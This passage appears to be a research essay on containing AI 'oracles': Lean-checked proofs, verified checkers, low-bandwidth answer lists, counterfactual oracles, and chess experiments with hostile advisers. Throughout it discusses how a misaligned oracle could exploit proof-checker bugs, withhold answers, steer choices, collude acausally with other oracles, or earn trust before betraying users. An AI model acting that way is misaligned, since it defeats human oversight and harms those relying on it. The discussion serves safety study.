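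The Riemann hypothesis specifies where the zeta function equals zero, and those zeros control how regularly prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician in Mills's report, released his proof on 20 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler "toy setting", after which Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

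The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Alpöge released no ordinary paper with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

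1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published these tests as four questions eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They matter because "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

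A person still has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a reader must understand to trust the result, and shows how one of them could have been wrong. The zeta function has no value at the number 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one there. The first formal version of the hypothesis did not exclude this point. If the arbitrary value had happened to be zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

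Alice's machine also depends on a flawless checker. Bob never questions this, but events in 2026 suggest that he should. According to skybrian's repost of *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, somebody published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, in July, and Lean accepted it only because of a bug. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more such bugs, which a researcher at OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. A misaligned oracle would have a strong reason to look for a bug like these, because it could use one to get a "yes" for anything.

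The best remedy so far is a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes building one of the two such checkers used on the Riemann proof. The reviewers also ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not run. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

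So the checking half of Alice's design now works in practice, on an argument far longer than any person could read. But Bob was right that the theorem does nothing to stop a dangerous AI. Even mathematicians would have gained little from a single "yes", since they had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They hope to learn from the ideas in the proof, which Alice's machine would have discarded.

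The result came from Claude, a general model rather than a sealed prover, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes it to "judicious and patient prompting". Alpöge had already used another general model, Claude Fable 5, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July, according to Smithsonian's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a different new result, and Anthropic says that Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper. Claude was therefore much more like an oracle that suggests theorems than one that answers "yes" or stays silent. The mathematical results of 2026 don't show that people could safely build and contain a powerful system to ask it for proofs.

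The proof affected people's expectations about AI more than their safety. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that a proof of the hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He thinks the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is well short of weapons grade but alarming because the same process might soon go further. Williams is less sure that the ability carries over to other work, and imagines AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

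Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that powerful AI is coming soon but considers it lucky that superhuman research ability has arrived before AI can act widely in the world on its own. Snider takes this as evidence that something like Carlsmith's sweet spot exists. An AI that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might be able to do something similar with the inner workings of a neural network. One commenter replied that this is good news only if alignment has a solution to find. If robust alignment is impossible, or far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, the same ability will speed up AI research and do little for safety.

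Snider offers only weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy, mostly that no misbehaviour made the news. His account also supports the worry about silence, because he doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had said that the problem was beyond it or had talked him into trying an easier one. An oracle that withheld the proof would have looked entirely normal, because according to Yudkowsky, forecasters were still expecting a proof in about 2035 only a week before the announcement.

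### A mathematical answer with security consequences

Bob complained about theorems that matter only to mathematicians. But computer security depends on the answers to some mathematical questions, and in July 2026 work on one of them produced a practical result about HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer confirm that a message or software update comes from its named sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

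*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. A fall from 128 bits to 64, for instance, would divide that work by about 18 billion billion. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

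This answer quickly changed what people did because they were already choosing a standard, and they needed no new theory to see why an attack requiring less computation mattered. Luckily, the answer also came before anyone had deployed HAWK, so it helped them choose without endangering anyone's data. The same result against a widely used scheme would have helped thieves and spies until everyone had replaced it, which could take years.

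A one-bit oracle might do better here than a system that explains its answers. "Yes, an attack requiring less computation than this limit exists" would be enough to make a careful committee reject a scheme, without revealing the method. But cryptographers often estimate how much computation an attack requires without being able to prove it, and the oracle could confirm only a provable figure. Silence would also be dangerous, because a committee might take it as a sign that the scheme was secure when the oracle had withheld an attack.

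Better signatures and fewer software flaws would make it harder to steal a dangerous model or tamper with the computers that contain one. This would be one of the many small reductions in risk described earlier, well short of a pivotal act. It would not stop a developer from building a dangerous model on purpose.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

The strongest reply to Bob is that people often know exactly what they want to prove about a program. Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that programmers try and can miss flaws that appear only on others.

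The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 include a small example in which a program doubles each whole number in a list and adds the result to a running total. The specification requires the final total to be even. The total starts at 0, which is even, and each step adds an even number, so the total stays even however long the list is. Lean can confirm this argument without running the program.

The example also shows that a proof may establish very little. A program that ignored the list and always returned 0 would meet the same specification. To rule this out, the programmer would have to require that the total equal twice the sum of the list. The checker cannot detect that the first specification was too weak, because it only compares the program with the specification it is given.

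*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a strategy for controlling advanced AI based on this method. People would write the specification, and a powerful AI would write both the program and a proof that the program meets it. A simple, trusted checker would then verify the proof, and computers would run only programs whose proofs had passed this check. Nobody would need to understand or trust the AI that wrote them. Even a superintelligent system could not break a mathematically proven guarantee, provided the assumptions behind it were true.

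This approach addresses two of the problems in Alice and Bob's dialogue. Nobody has to find a theorem that will save the world, because each new program has its own theorem. The AI's silence is also less dangerous, because a program without a proof doesn't run. A misaligned AI could still steer people by proving theorems only for the programs it preferred. But if the specification covers everything that matters, every program that runs will be safe.

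*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to AI systems that act in the world. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the model. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier may instead prove a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple also led the design of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its plan in 2024 was to combine world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks other AI agents before they do jobs such as balancing an electricity grid.

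Both proposals needed AI to become very good at writing formal proofs, and in 2026 it did. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People had already proved both theorems on paper, so the AI was translating known arguments rather than discovering new ones. But proofs about software are usually long and tedious rather than deep, and AI can now do that kind of work quickly.

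AI has also begun to write verified software. Claude converted zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, from C into Lean and then proved the new version correct. A tester later found bugs in two places the proof didn't cover: a part of the library that nobody had verified, and the underlying software that runs Lean programs. One of September's three flaws in Lean was also in this underlying layer, not in the checker's logic. A proof about a program assumes that everything the program runs on, including the memory and the processor, works as described. Bob's worry about radio signals from the circuits is the same type of objection.

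The correctness theorem for verified proof checkers may be the best example so far of a theorem that matters for bounded oracles. "This program never accepts a false proof" is precise, people knew they wanted it, and proving it makes every later "yes" from the checker more trustworthy. Similar candidates would be "no program inside this test environment can open a network connection" and "this chip runs only software with a valid signature". Companies that have trouble containing their own models, as Mills reported of Anthropic and OpenAI, could immediately use a proof of the network theorem. A developer could easily share such a proof with competitors, who could check it without trusting the developer.

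### The missing specifications

Specifications are much harder to write when the harm occurs outside a computer. For a machine that prints DNA to order, "Never print a sequence on this list" is a precise rule, and an AI could probably prove that the machine's software obeys it. But people actually want the machine never to print anything that could start an epidemic. To state that mathematically, somebody would have to describe how any possible sequence would behave in cells, bodies and crowds. Nobody can do that, and a proof based on a poor description would not show that the machine is safe in the real world.

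Large neural networks present a similar problem. People can write down every calculation that such a network performs, but they have no formula for "does not deceive its users" to check them against. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest here. Formal methods can show that an AI stays inside its test environment, but not yet that its advice is honest.

There are also limits on what any verifier can do. Rice's theorem of 1953 shows that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has some given property. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes from this and related theorems that nobody can build a universal test for safe AI. He also argues that no general method can tell in advance whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself.

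These results limit Tegmark and Omohundro's plan less than they might seem to. No method can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file, but it is easy to prove that a three-line program that only adds two numbers will not. Developers can accept only programs that come with a proof, and demand a new proof after each modification, so they don't have to judge every possible program. Such restrictions rule out many capable systems whose safety nobody can prove, which Gumbau Mezquita regards as a necessary sacrifice. A careless competitor could still use those systems.

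AI has made proofs easy to produce, but specifications are still scarce, so developers will be tempted to have AI write those too. Mathematicians have already started to do this. The company Axiom announced that its system had proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and wrote that the best evidence that the statement was correct was that the system had managed to prove it.

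That is reasonable evidence in mathematics, where a wrong definition usually makes a theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But mistakes in a safety specification tend to make it easier to satisfy. If it leaves out a type of harm, a successful proof won't reveal the omission. This is the same danger Bob saw when Alice wanted the oracle to suggest theorems. A misaligned AI that wrote 5,600 lines of safety definitions would need to leave only one gap it could exploit, and every proof that relied on those definitions could still be valid.

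## Choosing one option from a short list

Many questions that matter for AI risk, such as which research project deserves a grant, have no formal statement, so a proof checker cannot confirm the answers. For such questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a list that people fixed in advance. If no answer on the list would lead anyone to release the oracle, it cannot escape by answering, whatever its goals are.

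People can draw up the list by writing out every option and checking each one. Or they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm and allow any message shorter than that. A length limit lets the oracle answer a wider range of questions, but nobody knows where to set it.

### How the reward works

Suppose investors ask which of five companies' shares will rise most over the next week. They wait a week, rank the companies by how their shares did, and give the oracle the reward

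R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here o is the company the oracle named, |L| is the number of options on the list, and r(o) is that company's rank, where 1 is the best. Naming the best of the five earns a reward of 1, naming the second best earns 0.75, and naming the worst earns 0.

People can also use a subjective reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what its users want without being told, so users could ask for things they would recognise but cannot define. The oracle would then predict its users' later opinion.

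The reward must be episodic, meaning the oracle maximizes only the reward for its current answer. An oracle that also maximized later rewards might give a series of answers that each look harmless but together lead to its release. A commenter on Armstrong's forum post *Oracle paper* objected that this just assumes the AI will cooperate. Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can make that reward episodic and train the oracle on it.

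That reply covers what people reward, but not what goals the trained system ends up with. In a discussion under Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, one commenter compared a system that maximizes only its own reward with one that gives equal weight to its copies' rewards. It would be hard to distinguish the two by testing them on training questions. The fixed list would still work if the training failed.

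Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that publishing the answer should not change which answer is best. They call such questions "top answer preserving" and define them by adding a blank answer, ∅, to the list:

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

The left side is the option with the highest expected reward if the oracle stays silent. The right side is the option with the highest expected reward when people read its answer. The two should be the same option.

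Share prices can fail this test. Suppose three companies' shares would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle said nothing, and that being named adds two percentage points. If the oracle names the second company, its shares rise by 6%, more than the first company's 5%. Naming either of these two companies therefore earns the full reward, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the true answer. An oracle with a hidden reason to favour the second company could name it without losing any reward.

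### Picking a safety project to fund

*Contest* applies this design to AI safety. A funder has a list of a million possible projects and asks the oracle which team to support. The funder then picks another team at random, supports both for a year, and rewards the oracle if judges decide that its choice did better. The random team gives the judges something to compare the oracle's choice with.

A choice from a million options conveys log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text and too little for blackmail or a persuasive argument. A funder's list would be much shorter, and choosing among 500 grant applications takes only about 9 bits. Most wrong answers would waste a grant, which a funder can survive. The oracle also cannot add a project of its own, although this limits it to projects that people have already thought of.

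The funder can use the answer immediately, because the chosen team can start work before the judges reach a verdict. But the funder must wait a year to learn anything about the oracle's judgement, and will then have only one result. If the period in which AI is both useful and controllable lasts only months, the funder will have to rely on the oracle before seeing any evidence that it chooses well.

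The comparison with a random team also gives the oracle a lot of freedom. If the judges are accurate, a project better than 99% of the others will beat a random one about 99% of the time, so the oracle could choose any of the top 10,000 projects and lose at most about 1% of its expected reward. A slight preference for projects that help it in some other way might then decide which one it names. The 2017 paper has a better version that bases the reward on how much better the oracle's project was. A funder could also compare the oracle's choice with one made by human reviewers, since beating a random project does not show that the oracle is better than the usual process.

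The judges' ability to recognise better safety work matters more than any of this, but random mistakes would do surprisingly little damage. Suppose that project quality and the judges' errors follow equally wide bell curves, and that the oracle names whichever of the million projects the judges will rate highest. On average, that project would be about 3.4 standard deviations better than the mean, which puts it in the top 0.03%.

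Mistakes that the judges share are much worse. If judges tend to overrate work that produces an impressive demonstration within a year, the oracle will pick the project that benefits most from this bias. It might choose a method that makes a chatbot sound honest over slower research on whether the chatbot is honest. The longer the list, the more likely it is to contain a project that looks excellent but achieves nothing, or one that mainly helps people build more powerful AI. Carlsmith raises the same worry, that people may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, and limiting the oracle's answer to 20 bits does not address it.

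The judges may also favour the oracle's choice because they know the oracle made it. An easy remedy is to hide the choice, as in another contest entry, where the oracle picks the most overlooked comment on a forum and judges see it among several random ones without knowing which is which. A funder could similarly keep the oracle's choice secret from both the judges and the teams. This would also help keep the question top answer preserving, since a team that knew it had been chosen might attract better researchers.

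The method seems most suitable for projects whose results people can test, such as finding flaws in a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. It is least suitable for theoretical work whose value may be unclear for a decade.

### How short answers add up

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a case in which people are confident only that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, which is enough to choose among 32 options. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so people might be tempted to ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second.

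Splitting an answer between two oracles is safe if people can check the first half on its own, because they can then run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before they start the second. But if they can judge the answer only once they have both halves, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Every 5-bit half may be harmless on its own while some of the 1,024 combinations are dangerous. If a combination led people to release both oracles, each would receive more reward than it could get by answering honestly.

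The difference is like that between ten padlocks and one safe with a ten-digit combination. Someone who receives the padlock keys one at a time can test each key as it arrives, but someone opening the safe must enter all ten digits before learning whether any of them was right.

By this standard, the million-project question is too long. With a 5-bit limit, the funder would have to divide the projects into 32 groups, ask which group was best, and repeat the process three more times. If checking each stage meant funding projects and waiting a year, the choice would take four years. The funder would do better to have human reviewers cut the list to 32 projects first, though they might throw out the best one.

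The two oracles may not need to communicate to collude. The forum post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes one oracle that predicts share prices and another that predicts crop yields. Each has to predict a world that contains the other's answers. If each expects the other to output part of the code for a hostile AI, both predictions can come true, because the resulting AI would manipulate the prices and the harvest to match. The post argues that many low-bandwidth oracles have the same weakness, even if each cares only about its own question.

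This would require extraordinarily accurate predictions, and the post supports the idea with an argument rather than an experiment. It is hard to imagine a dangerous message spread across two 5-bit answers, but easier with a thousand such answers, which total 5,000 bits, or about 625 characters. Someone who wants to use many oracles should therefore settle and check each answer before asking for the next.

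### When one bit is enough

Alice asks an oracle which of two policies to choose. Bob objects that a misaligned oracle would name whichever one helped a future hostile AI. His objection applies even though a list of two is the shortest possible. If the choice is whether to sign a treaty on AI chips, the oracle's one-bit answer could matter more than a large amount of technical advice.

A similar problem can arise in ordinary technical choices. Suppose engineers ask an oracle which of two reputable database programs they should use to store its records. Both would do the job, but one comes with a default password that administrators often forget to change. An oracle that wanted to escape would recommend that one, and the engineers might all agree.

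Another contest entry, "Consequentialist", makes Alice's question more general. People list possible actions, ask the oracle which would have the best consequences, and carry out the one it picks. Judges later reward the oracle according to how well things went. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI were about to appear and one of the actions would stop it, the oracle would advise against that action, because the hostile AI could take over and give the oracle the maximum reward.

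An oracle with a perfectly episodic reward could still give this advice, because the takeover would increase its reward for the current question. This argument assumes that the hostile AI would reward the oracle, and that it would take over before the judges decided the reward. People could therefore reduce the danger by settling the reward within days, but they can rarely judge a policy that quickly.

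The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how much harm an answer can do. We also need to know how bad the worst option on the list is. Let b be the value of the best option, w the value of the worst, and d the value of what people would do without advice. Suppose a friendly oracle would name the best option and a hostile one the worst. If p is the probability that the oracle is friendly, then following its advice without question is worthwhile when

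p > (d − w) / (b − w)

For a research grant, we might set d at 0, b at 20 and w at −1, because the worst result is a wasted grant. The funder should then follow the advice if the oracle has more than about a 5% chance of being friendly. For a choice between national policies, w might be −100, and people would need to be more than 83% sure that the oracle is friendly. These values are invented, but they show why a one-word answer that is safe enough to follow on a grant may be too risky to follow on a national policy.

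The best questions offer a list where every option is tolerable and at least one is very good. People should write the list themselves and be willing to let an enemy choose from it. It also helps if they can reverse the choice and see its results soon.

"Bug Finder", another contest entry, meets these conditions fairly well. The oracle names a location in a program and a type of bug, such as insecure cryptography. Experts check that location and reward the oracle according to how serious the bug is. With ten million lines of code and four types of bug, the answer contains about 25 bits, far more than a choice between two policies, but a wrong answer wastes only an afternoon of the experts' time. A misaligned oracle could still direct them to minor bugs and away from one it could exploit, so a finished search does not prove that the program is secure. The owner could also use the answers to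 attack other people's computers.

An entry called "Plan Criticism" does the same for plans to build an aligned AI. People list possible objections to a plan, and the oracle picks the one most worth thinking about. They spend equal time on that objection and on a random one, then reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. Finding one fatal flaw this way could stop a developer from building something dangerous, and people would understand the flaw themselves before acting on it. This seems a better use of a short answer than asking the oracle whether the plan is safe.

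### Advice from an adviser who may be hostile

The formula assumes that people either obey the oracle or ignore it. In practice, they can weigh its advice against their own judgement, which may help if they are good at spotting bad advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes studying this with chess, because machines already play it far better than people.

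The researchers would train four AI players: an opponent, a weak player that receives advice, a friendly oracle trained to help this player win, and a hostile oracle trained to make it lose. The weak player is told the probability of getting each oracle, but not which one it has. It chooses a move before seeing the advice, and can then keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggests. The researchers would look for the probability of friendliness below which the player ignores the advice. They would consider a threshold of 40% worse than one of 20%, since it would mean that even a fairly trustworthy oracle was useless.

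A chess player who is about to lose will take advice from almost anyone. Miller and colleagues want to exclude losing positions because researchers would learn little from them about how to handle an oracle. Outside chess, a government that expected a rival to build a dangerous AI within weeks might likewise follow an oracle it would normally ignore.

Their paper also uses a game to explain when a good record should earn trust. A player opens two of many doors, one after the other, and an oracle suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle reveals the great prize first. A hostile oracle would never do so, because the most it could then do with the player's trust is withhold the small prize. The player can therefore trust an oracle that has revealed the great prize.

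Suppose that one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens that door second, and that the trap's harm would far outweigh the benefit of the great prize. A hostile oracle would then direct the player to the great prize first, so that the player trusts its next suggestion. Good advice therefore no longer shows that the oracle is friendly. For the same reason, ten years of excellent advice about grants would be poor evidence that an oracle can be trusted with a treaty.

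Forum users have tried a version of this experiment with human advisers. Zane's *Deception Chess* (2023) describes a game in which a weak player faced a computer with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. The player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had planned to give good advice at first and betray him later, but the computer's position collapsed before he could. The liar had also warned the player that a queen move the honest adviser recommended might get the queen trapped. He had invented the danger, but a chess engine later showed that it was real.

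In the second game, a beginner had one honest and two lying advisers, and the gap in skill between player and advisers was wider than in the first. He lost, partly because he was short of time and confused about chess notation. He was right about who was lying, but he still made the decisive capture that the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder. The player in the first game had won despite trusting the wrong adviser. Zane organised only these two games, which are far too few to support a conclusion, and none of the advisers was close to superhuman.

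Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) ran a larger experiment with language models instead of people. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed four possible chess moves and voted on one. In some games, one of the four was an imposter that argued for a weak move. The researchers tested 14 arrangements with 20 games each and measured the final position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A positive score means the group was ahead.

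| Arrangement | Median final score |
|---|---|
| One model playing alone | 0 |
| Four honest models | +198 |
| Four honest models, warned of a possible imposter | +46.5 |
| Three honest models and the strongest imposter | −284.5 |
| The same imposter, with the group warned | +145 |
| The same imposter, with a separate detector that silently expels suspects | +262 |

One imposter therefore did more damage than the other three models could repair. The warning undid most of this damage, but it did harm when all the models were honest, because they began to accuse each other and sometimes themselves. If we treat the medians as averages, the warning is worthwhile when the chance of an imposter is above about 26%. A warned group with an imposter still beat a model playing alone, which suggests advice can be useful even when some of the advisers are hostile.

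Le Mercier and colleagues used one model and one game, and their imposter was about as capable as the honest models. The imposter could also invent reasons that made a weak move look good, whereas a low-bandwidth oracle could only name a move. But the honest models could discuss the position as equals, which people could not do with a vastly superior oracle.

Even a move given without explanation can help a lot. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured how much a weak chess program gains if a much stronger one occasionally chooses a move for it. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and each average comes from a million games. Without help, the weak program averaged about 0.51. One move at a moment chosen by the helper raised this to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. One move at a random moment made no real difference, and even five at random moments raised the score only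 to 0.585.

A chess position usually offers about 30 legal moves, so naming one takes roughly 5 bits. Most of the benefit in Keren's experiment came from choosing when to speak. This supports fixing the questions and their timing in advance, as Alice did, because an oracle that chooses when to speak has much more influence than the length of its answers suggests. But with the timing fixed, people would lose much of the benefit of a friendly oracle unless they could identify the important moments themselves. Keren did not test a hostile helper.

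Studies outside chess suggest that people should not rely on a single adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. When one AI argued for an answer that was right half the time, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When two AIs argued for opposite answers, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a larger effect in AI judges that were mostly right at the start. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 75% after they heard a single advocate, while judges who heard a debate stayed above 90%.

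Unlike these advisers, a low-bandwidth oracle cannot explain its choice. If two oracles name different research projects, a funder can see that they disagree, but neither oracle can point out what is wrong with the other's choice.

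## Predicting what people would have written without the oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can explain its answers at any length. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. The drawback is that its answers describe a slightly different world, in which people never saw them.

### Rewarding only the unread answers

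Suppose investors ask what profit a company will make next year. The oracle writes down a number, and a random device decides what happens next:

- Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then does anybody read the number.
- In a small share of cases, say 1%, there is an erasure, and nobody ever sees the number. An automatic system stores it, waits for the company to report its profit, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

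The operators erase only a few answers, chosen at random, because erasing all of them would be just as safe but would make the oracle useless. The oracle is rewarded only for erased answers, and it cannot tell in advance which those will be. Its best policy is therefore to write every answer as if nobody will read it.

In symbols, let F be the profit, o the oracle's answer, and E the event of an erasure. The reward is

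R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 costs the oracle 4 points on average, while 4 or 8 would cost it 8. The plain size of the error would not work as a penalty, because 4, 6 and 8 would all cost 2.

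With the squared error, the expected reward is

P(E) × [−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²]

The first factor is the erasure rate, which scales the reward but doesn't change which answer is best. Var(F | E) measures how unpredictable the profit is after an erasure, and the oracle cannot affect this because nobody reads its answer. The oracle can only change the last term, which it makes zero by answering o = E(F | E), the expected profit if nobody reads the answer.

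This works only for questions that an automatic system can score. The answer to "Will this medical treatment work?" is informative only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. The operators also must not ask a second oracle an erased question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

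Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erasures, when nobody read the forecast. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not when people read the forecast.

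Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast. The network correctly predicts 6, but once people read this, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 7.8 would have produced 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 would have produced about 9.5. Only one forecast p makes itself exactly true:

p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would settle on that forecast. It would always be right, but it would also raise the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual oracle's answer is 1.8 too low, though investors who knew how the market reacts could correct for that.

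The same process that raises profits can also make a disaster more likely. Suppose a bank has a 40% chance of failing if depositors hear nothing, and publishing a probability p changes that chance to 0.4 + 0.4p. A forecast of two-thirds is self-confirming, because publishing it makes the chance of failure two-thirds. But a forecaster penalised by the squared error does better by announcing that failure is certain. The bank then fails 80% of the time, and the average penalty drops from 0.22 to 0.20 because the outcome is easier to predict. So a proper scoring rule does not guarantee an honest forecast when people read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) develops rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a self-confirming one as the designer likes.

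A counterfactual oracle would say 40%, and so would have no reason to start a panic. But if the bank published that figure, the chance of failure would rise to 56%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions for this reason. Anyone who reads the answer knows that "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, so the oracle has described a situation the reader is not in.

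Heitzig worries that a question may have several self-confirming answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. A forecast of 10% would come true by discouraging investors, and one of 90% would come true by encouraging them. By choosing between these forecasts, the oracle would determine the company's chances. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a range, using a rule fixed in advance. In simple cases, the range runs from the forecast if nothing were published to the number the forecast would settle on if it were repeatedly published and updated. For the profit example above, the range would be 6 to 10.5. If investors acted on the midpoint, 8.25, the profit would be 9.15, which is inside the range.

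The rule gives the oracle no choice, but the range can leave out something important. If the start-up has a 40% chance when nobody hears a forecast, and repeated publication lowers the forecast to 10%, the simple rule gives a range of 10% to 40%. The founder never learns that a forecast of 90% would also have come true. Heitzig has a variant that includes every self-confirming answer, but here it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use to her.

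People can also change their behaviour to match a forecast that contains no information. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants played the same game five times, taking either one box or two, and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. For one group, the AI always predicted two boxes, and its accuracy rose over the rounds because more people took two. For another group, it always predicted one box, and its accuracy stayed about the same. Someone who saw only the first group's results might have thought that the AI was improving.

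### The contest and Wei Dai's forum posts

Forecasting profits does nothing to reduce the risk from dangerous AI. In *Contest*, Armstrong asked for questions that would be both safe and useful. He offered $350 for the best question to each kind of oracle and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. Entrants had to specify how long the oracle's episode would last and how to calculate the oracle's reward by the end of the episode. Entries closed on 31 August 2019, and Armstrong announced the results in June 2020.

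The counterfactual prize went to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. Armstrong thought the best entries for this design sped up difficult human work by having the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. He found Wei Dai's the most useful of these.

In Wei Dai's main entry, the operators ask the oracle to predict the best posts that will appear during some future period on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish work on alignment. If there is no erasure, researchers read the predicted posts immediately. If there is an erasure, they carry on as usual. At the end of the period, a machine-learning model compares the hidden prediction with the posts that readers rated highest, and the oracle gets a higher reward the closer they match.

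The entry does well on several of the criteria for a good question. The posts are in ordinary language, and researchers can check them as they would check one another's work. They should resemble what those researchers would have written anyway, so nobody has to rely on an idea that no person could follow. Better alignment research is also directly relevant to the danger from AI.

The oracle hastens human work in the sense that it looks for the text most similar to what a certain group of people would publish by a certain date, rather than for the best possible theory of alignment. If the group would spend the year on a mistaken approach, an accurate oracle will reproduce their mistakes. And because texts can't be averaged, an oracle that is unsure which discovery the group will make may write something vague that partly matches every possibility.

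The oracle would still need to be very capable. To predict that somebody will prove a new result next March and write out the proof, it has to find the proof itself. Yudkowsky's claim that useful answers require a powerful system therefore still applies to the entry, which relies on the reward to keep such a system from using its abilities against the reader.

### What erasures cost

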